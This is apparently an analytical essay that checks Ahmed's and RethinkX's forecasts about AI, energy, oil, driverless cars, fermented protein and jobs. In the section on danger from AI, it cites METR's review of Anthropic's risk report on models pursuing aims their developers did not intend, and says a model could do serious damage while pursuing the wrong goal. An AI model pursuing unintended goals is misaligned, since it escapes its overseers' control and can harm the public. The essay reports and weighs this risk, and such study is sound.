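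These links are plausible, but cheap AI doesn't make everything else cheap at the same rate. If AI affects a share *f* of a product's cost and makes that part *k* times cheaper, the total falls to 1 − *f* + *f*/*k* of its old level. If running the grid accounted for a fifth of the price of electricity and AI made that part ten times cheaper, the price would fall by only 18 percent, because the panels, cables and batteries would cost as much as before. AI can save more where it improves the product itself, as when a new yeast strain makes more protein from the same sugar.

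AI also depends on energy, one of the sectors it is supposed to transform. In *The End of Scarcity*, Ahmed writes that rapid advances in AI "will only be feasible" with a greatly enlarged, planet-wide renewable energy system. AI uses a great deal of energy, he reasons, and the oversized solar and wind grid he favors would have surplus power at almost no extra cost for most of the year. He lists computing among the uses for that surplus.

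AI has already advanced very quickly without such a system, so the claim is wrong as he states it. Most data centers run on ordinary grid electricity, often with help from diesel generators and natural gas, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). SEforALL's *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade* does link technology companies to around 40 percent of the corporate renewable power contracts signed in 2025. But the owners of expensive chips want to run them day and night, and surplus solar power comes mostly at midday. A safer claim is that AI can't keep growing on fossil fuels for decades without serious harm to the climate.

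### Two outcomes

Ahmed thinks nothing short of a global catastrophe will stop the spread of AI, but he expects its effects to depend on the Organizing System. If today's companies and governments stay in control, automation will enrich them and create "a vast new global underclass". A universal basic income would then serve mainly to prevent an uprising. Ahmed expects conflict and economic dislocation to bring such a society down.

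In the better outcome, machines do most of the manual work, and households and local businesses own the means of producing energy, food and information. People no longer need wages to survive, and new institutions distribute the gains while keeping the economy within planetary boundaries. Ahmed says these institutions must be based on shared values and collective intelligence, but he doesn't explain how they would make decisions or why the current owners would give up power to them.

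Ahmed thinks the best design for the new technologies will push society toward distributed networks. That may be true of solar panels, but advanced AI pushes toward centralization. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025), the economist Servaas Storm puts planned investment in data centers at $5 trillion between 2026 and 2030, and few organizations can build on that scale. Anyone can rent a chatbot cheaply, but the company that owns it decides how it behaves and who may use it.

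Ahmed may also be too confident that the bad outcome would destroy itself. Arbib and Seba's dystopian breakthrough could last a long time, since many of the civilizations in their table relied on forced labor and survived for centuries. AI could make such a regime more durable by making surveillance and policing cheaper, so a long-lived tyranny is a third possibility alongside breakthrough and collapse.

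### Is AI hardware or software?

AI is hard to place in Ahmed's comparison of production to hardware and culture to software. He calls information one of the five sectors of production, which would make AI hardware. But people also use AI to choose their news, draft policies and advise officials, activities that belong to what he calls software. One passage of *The End of Scarcity* defines hardware as energy, transport, food and materials, and puts informational systems under software, but a later passage adds information to the production technologies and describes AI as its latest transformation.

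Ahmed's remedy is to update society's software so that it can manage the new hardware. If AI already shapes the software, people will rely partly on AI when they decide how to govern it, and AI's owners will influence the rules meant to restrain them. That makes Ahmed's worry about ownership more serious. It also makes his "information gap" between hardware and software harder to identify, because AI is part of both.

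### The case against AGI

Ahmed gives four reasons for rejecting AGI. He takes the first two from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by the machine learning engineer Erik Larson. Larson argues that current AI works by induction, meaning it finds patterns in past observations and extends them to similar cases. A program that has seen thousands of labeled pictures of cats can recognize another cat, but on this view it can't produce an idea that isn't already in its data. Ahmed concludes that a chatbot "cannot in itself generate fundamentally new knowledge".

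Larson's second claim is that human reasoning depends on abduction, which means forming new explanations. People explained falling apples by gravity and mountains by continental drift, though nobody had observed a gravitational field or watched a continent move. They guessed at a hidden cause, tested the guess and discarded it if it failed. According to Larson, nobody has a good theory of how the mind does this, so nobody knows how to build a machine that does it.

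AI has since produced new knowledge of the kind Ahmed ruled out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a case in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Finding such an algorithm had been an unsolved problem for decades, so the model can't have copied the answer from its training data.

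A defender of Larson could reply that mathematics is a special case, since a computer can check its guesses there, and that abduction is about explaining the world. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing that kind of abduction. It belongs to a series of tests begun by François Chollet, the AI researcher who supplied Ahmed's third argument. It puts the player in small, unfamiliar game environments without instructions, so the player must guess the rules and the goal, then test and revise those guesses. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

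Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). These scores are strong evidence that the models can form and test guesses about unfamiliar situations. The models' developers did not first need a theory of abduction, just as farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without a theory of genetics. The scores don't establish AGI, because small games are far simpler than a laboratory or a parliament.

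Ahmed's third premise is that intelligence is collective. Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly in language, tools and institutions, and that a child who grows up without them does not develop it. He therefore thought a better brain alone would achieve little, and saw no reason to expect a machine to improve itself suddenly and without limit. This is a reasonable argument against a runaway intelligence explosion in one isolated machine, but a poor one against AGI, because AI models learn from civilization's writing and can use its tools.

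The fourth premise is that progress was close to its limit. Ahmed cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 as evidence of diminishing returns from larger models, and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending. He added that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation, but the model behind the new algorithm belongs to the sixth. Altman had also said that OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways", which proved to be the more important part of his remark. A paper by Grogan, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), describes a shift from ever larger initial training runs to further training afterward and more computing time for each problem. Storm still argued in December 2025 that scaling "must fail". Results since then count against the technical side of that forecast, though investors could still lose their money.

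Ahmed also appeals to the philosopher David Chalmers, who asks why physical processes in the brain produce conscious experience at all. Nobody has answered that question, but it has little bearing on what AI can do, because a machine could match people at every kind of mental work whether or not it feels anything.

### Danger from AI and danger from its owners

Ahmed dismisses AGI and sees the existential danger in people instead. Following Chollet, he fears that corporations and governments will use AI to manipulate human behavior on a huge scale. This would happen just when societies most need clear collective judgment to deal with climate, energy and economic crises. A society that can't agree on what is happening to it can't reorganize, so in his theory manipulation could be enough to turn a possible renewal into a collapse.

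Ahmed was too quick to set aside danger from AI itself. Some of the best evidence comes from *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

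METR's best guess is consistent with Ahmed's view that the risk from AI itself was low, but not with his reason for it. He thought the limits on AI's abilities were fundamental, but the past three years suggest they are temporary. A model also doesn't need to be conscious, or better than people at everything, to do serious damage while pursuing the wrong goal.

His concern with concentrated power holds even though his case against AGI fails, and more capable AI strengthens it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, a small group could govern without them. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of it rebelling but increase this one, because it would obey whoever owned it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and so has reason to play the problem down, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* reports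 that he lists authoritarian takeover beside out-of-control superintelligence among the catastrophes AI might bring.

AI could also threaten democracy through public finance. The Independent Media Institute (2026) published an article arguing that democracy's durability has depended partly on the fiscal systems that fund it, and that a society's complexity does not determine its form of government. If that is right, a state that drew most of its income from a few AI companies would have less need to bargain with ordinary taxpayers. This threat is more specific than manipulation, and a government could respond by spreading ownership or changing the tax system. Ahmed's emphasis on manipulation is harder to assess because he gives no measure of how much AI has changed people's beliefs or votes.

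### What Ahmed has written since 2023

Ahmed has returned to AI several times, but mostly in passing. *The End of Scarcity*, written in October 2024 or later, repeats the two outcomes and adds automated warfare and invasion of privacy to the list of abuses. In *When Systems Crack* (Ahmed, 2025), a bulletin from that summer, he interprets China's new plan for global AI governance as an attempt to write "the rules of the next world-system" and predicts that national sovereignty will increasingly depend on who owns the networks and "who governs the algorithms". His 2023 concern about control by companies thus extends to control by rival states.

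In the same bulletin, Ahmed took Microsoft's $4 trillion valuation as a sign that capital was moving into "intangible" businesses that use fewer physical resources. This conflicts with his earlier description of AI as energy-intensive, because Microsoft's AI business depends on data centers full of chips, cooling equipment and power lines.

In 2026, Ahmed announced in *Something is ending. Something better is beginning* that his newsletter, Age of Transformation, would become Phase Shift and move to a new site. He promised future work on "how to navigate the rise of AI". Until then, the newsletter's AI page listed only the two essays from 2023, and its archive shows no later essay devoted to AI. He does not withdraw his case against AGI in the announcement or in his other archived writing from 2025 and 2026, and no revision has turned up elsewhere.

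## How accurate have the forecasts been?

RethinkX has predicted prices much better than how people would respond to them. Seba's forecasts of cheap solar power and batteries largely came true, but the collapses RethinkX expected in oil, car ownership and cattle farming are far behind schedule. The record on AI is more mixed, and some of Ahmed's most important forecasts are for dates still a decade away.

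| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power at 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2010 | 2020 | Met at good sites, slightly late as a world average |
| Batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour or less | 2010 | 2020 | Met, at about $150 |
| 20 million US solar installations | 2014 | 2022 | Missed, with 3.6 million |
| Oil demand to peak at 100 million barrels a day | 2017 | 2020 | Missed, with about 105 million in 2025 |
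| Oil at about $25 a barrel | 2017 | 2021 | Missed, with an average of about $71 |
| Oil demand down by 30 million barrels a day | 2017 | 2030 | About 102 million, and likely to rise in 2027 |
| 95% of US passenger miles in shared driverless electric cars | 2017 | 2030 | Far below 1% |
| Precision fermentation at about $10 per kilogram | 2019 | 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Half as many US cows and a bankrupt cattle industry | 2019 | 2030 | Herd about 8% smaller by early 2025 |
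| A GPT-3-level model trained for $30 | 2023 | 2030 | Plausible, but hard to verify |
| Rapid automation of manual work | 2023 | Late 2030s | Not yet due |

### The successes RethinkX lists

Arbib and Seba open *Rethinking Humanity* with a list of forecasts that they say show the power of their method. In 2010, when solar power cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Seba predicted 3 to 5 cents by 2020. By their account, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 7 cents by 2030. Seba also predicted that the price of lithium-ion batteries would fall from $1,100 per kilowatt-hour to $200 or less. In 2013, the consultancy PwC was still forecasting $300.

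These forecasts were very good. Arbib and Seba predicted that solar would cost under 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency's world average for new large plants that year was 5.7 cents, but it fell below 5 cents soon afterward. The forecast was a year or two early, which is a small error when predicting a threefold fall in price.

But RethinkX chose which forecasts to list, and it included no failures. It also scores some forecasts generously. Seba had predicted a 200-mile electric car for $30,000, which would undercut the average new gasoline car in America, but RethinkX's example is a Chinese model that Americans could not buy. RethinkX supports its claim that coal collapsed with a 96 percent fall in an index of coal companies' shares, yet the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Arbib and Seba cite Tesla's crash figures for Autopilot to show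 that self-driving technology had become several times safer than people. But Autopilot needed a human ready to take over, and drivers used it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer.

### Oil

The oil forecast is the most doubtful entry on the list. In 2017, RethinkX predicted that demand would peak at 100 million barrels a day by 2020 and fall by 30 million by 2030. In June 2020, Arbib and Seba wrote that the fall had "already happened". Demand had plunged that spring because governments shut down much of the economy to slow Covid-19, and it recovered when they reopened it. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged about $71 a barrel in 2021, nearly three times the $25 that RethinkX had predicted in 2017 and repeated in 2020.

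The IEA now expects oil demand to average 102.3 million barrels a day in 2026, 2.7 million less than in 2025 (崔, *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, Xinhua, 2026). Most of the fall comes from the war on Iran. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) attributes the weak demand to disrupted Gulf exports and high prices, but adds that electrification and more efficient vehicles are slowing the recovery in demand for road fuel. Electric cars are therefore having some of the effect RethinkX predicted, but on a much smaller scale.

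The IEA expects oil demand to rise by 2 million barrels a day in 2027. If it does, demand will have to fall by a third in the following three years to meet the 2030 forecast. By comparison, a major war in the Gulf has reduced demand by less than 3 percent in a year.

RethinkX did better on car sales. It predicted that sales of new combustion-engine cars would peak by 2020, and they peaked in the late 2010s. But cars last well over a decade, so the number on the road can keep growing for years after sales decline. Cheap electric cars also don't replace the oil that planes, ships and plastics factories need.

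### Driverless cars

RethinkX expected shared driverless electric cars to disrupt transport as soon as 2021 and to account for 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030. The leading service, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and that it operated in 15 American cities by October 2026. That month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service area in one week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

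Waymo still drives only roughly one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive, even counting the miles its cars drive empty. It covers about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has about 3,600 cars in its ten largest markets, according to Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026). RethinkX expected driverless fleets to take more than 200 million cars off American roads.

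For driverless cars to account for 95 percent of miles by the end of 2030, the ratio of driverless miles to all other miles would have to grow more than twentyfold every year, assuming growth follows a logistic curve. If the ratio tripled each year, as Waymo's rides did in 2025, driverless cars would reach 95 percent in about 2038. If it grew by 50 percent a year, they would get there in the late 2050s. If rival fleets doubled today's total, these dates would come less than two years sooner.

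Ridership in California, Waymo's largest market, is growing at the slower rate. Using state data, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that rides in September 2026 were 50 percent higher than a year earlier, but only about 8 percent above the weekly peak in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months between April and September. Ridership may grow faster in newer cities.

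Hubbard's figures also raise doubts about cost. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger, and remote staff had to help them about four times in every 100 rides. RethinkX predicted that shared driverless cars would cut the energy used in transport by 80 percent, which is harder to achieve when the cars drive almost half their miles empty. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, Hong reports. The loss includes other businesses and the cost of expansion, so we can't work out the cost of a ride from it, but it is not evidence of the tenfold saving that RethinkX expected to make people give up their cars.

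Ahmed's dates have held up better. In his 2023 essay on AI, he used robotics entrepreneur Edwin Olson's estimate that self-driving performance was doubling every 16 months, which pointed to full autonomy around 2035. He thought AI would bring this forward to the early 2030s. In his draft paper, he more cautiously predicted safe self-driving cars between 2030 and 2035 and wide adoption between 2040 and 2045. Waymo has already shown that these dates were too pessimistic for mapped areas of selected cities. For cars that can drive almost anywhere without remote help, the early 2030s remains a reasonable guess.

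### Cows and fermented protein

RethinkX's food forecasts depend on precision fermentation becoming cheaper than farming. Ahmed wrote in 2023 that its cost had fallen from $1 million per kilogram in 2000 to $100, and repeated RethinkX's prediction that it would reach about $10 by 2025, low enough to compete with dairy. If the cost was still $100 when he wrote, it had to fall by about two-thirds in each of the next two years, roughly twice its average pace since 2000. Producers rarely publish their costs, so it is hard to know whether any of them reached $10.

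Farms show little sign of the disruption. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 94 million cattle nationwide at the start of 2020 and 87 million five years later. Much of that fall happened because drought and expensive feed led ranchers to sell breeding cows. The number of dairy cows, which fermented milk protein should threaten first, hardly changed. Beef prices also reached record highs in 2025, when the industry should already have been losing customers if it was going to be bankrupt within five years.

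A cheaper protein would still need further processing before it could replace a steak, and shoppers would have to want the result. Whey powder in a factory-made snack is much easier to replace. So even if RethinkX is right about fermentation costs, its forecast for cattle numbers could be wrong.

### The cost of training AI

Ahmed used projections from the investment firm ARK Invest to argue that AI would spread like earlier disruptions. ARK reported that training a language model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, and predicted that it would cost $30 by 2030. The first two figures imply a fall of about 70 percent a year. Eight more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $30, so the forecast extends the trend between the first two figures.

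A current price is hard to find because few people now have any reason to train a model only as good as GPT-3, but a rough check is possible. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A chip that costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 218,000 hours to repeat the job, which would cost about $440,000. Better training methods would therefore have to provide nearly all of the saving since 2022. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

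If the training cost halved every eight to 14 months after GPT-3 appeared, it would fall to between about $500 and about $9,000 by the end of 2026. ARK's forecast implies a cost of about $3,600 at that point, so it is roughly on course if methods have kept improving at the same rate. A real training run would be stronger evidence, because methods that save computing in large models may save less in very small ones.

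Even if the forecast comes true, it covers only the cost of a 2020 model, which hardly anyone will want in 2030. It can't be used to predict what companies will pay for the best AI available then. Developers have used the savings from falling costs to build more capable models, and total spending has risen. Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on infrastructure for AI, reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, according to Hong.

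### Which jobs first?

Ahmed expected self-driving technology to spread to other machines and begin rapidly disrupting manual work in the late 2030s. He thought AI's effect on cognitive work was unclear. As evidence that AI might help workers without replacing them, he cited a study in which it mainly improved the output of less experienced staff. Ahmed was more confident in the 2024 draft, which says AI is "unlikely to disrupt more complex forms of labour" in most areas of employment.

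So far AI has had its clearest effects on work done at a screen. The study Ahmed cited covered customer support agents, an occupation that has since begun to shrink. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, though timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

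Programming has changed more, but the amount of code written has grown faster than the amount of software released. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of code changes they submitted doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

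Robots show less sign of a takeoff. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Adam Dorr of RethinkX has nevertheless made bolder forecasts. In 2024, he forecast that humanoid robots would cost less than $10 an hour when they reached the market, less than $1 before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. A year later, he told the Guardian that machines could make almost all human labor obsolete by 2045, including the cognitive work Ahmed had left open.

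Those prices require robots that are cheap to buy and run. A robot that works 20 hours a day for five years works 36,500 hours. For it to cost less than $1 an hour, its purchase, electricity and repairs must total less than $36,500, which seems achievable with mass production. At 10 cents an hour, they must total less than $3,650. Cheaper AI would do little to help reach the second target, because motors, batteries and repairs would make up most of the cost.

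### Why prices were easier to predict than adoption

Solar power is the clearest example of Seba getting cost right but adoption badly wrong. In 2014, he predicted that the United States would go from 300,000 solar installations to 20 million by 2022. According to Ahmed's draft, it reached 3.6 million. The forecast required growth of about 69 percent a year. Actual growth was about 36 percent, which is still fast, but over eight years the difference made the forecast more than five times too high. Counting installations also understates the growth of solar power, since one large solar farm can produce as much as thousands of rooftops.

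Solar panels and batteries are standard goods that factories make in enormous numbers, so manufacturers learn quickly and costs follow a fairly steady path. Ahmed's draft cites research that found a clear link between rising production and falling cost in 62 technologies. Adoption involves many more decisions. A household that wants solar power has to find an installer, pay for labor, and get a permit and a grid connection, and cheaper panels don't necessarily make any of these cheaper.

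The forecast for driverless cars failed because the cars were not ready in 2021, and they still seem expensive to run. Regulators can't be responsible for most of that delay. In its oil forecast, RethinkX seems to have confused how fast new sales can change with how fast people replace what they already own. In food, the cost of the new products remains uncertain, and consumers have hardly begun to choose whether to buy them.

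Chatbots faced none of these obstacles, because users already owned phones and computers, needed no permit and did not have to give up anything to try one. In 2023, Ahmed expected mass adoption to take 10 to 15 years, but OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

Ahmed reports that RethinkX expected solar, wind and batteries to dominate energy as early as 2035, but warned that regulatory barriers and poor financing could significantly delay them. Ahmed makes a similar point about social and political barriers. They are right that these barriers matter, but the forecasts are hard to judge without an estimate of how large the effects would be or when they would occur. If RethinkX takes credit for correct forecasts and blames governments for wrong ones, its record can never count against its method.

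In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan include such barriers in their predictions. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also point to public resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes can kill.

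The programming results fit this view well. AI made writing code much faster, but people still had to review it, decide what to build and find users. The view explains Waymo less fully, because high costs and technical limits also hold it back.

Institutions can also change suddenly, which makes the timing of adoption hard to predict from any curve. Hubbard reports that in August 2026 California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into a much larger area, and the number of districts in its filings rose from 1,796 to 6,298. Waymo says it will enter the new districts gradually.
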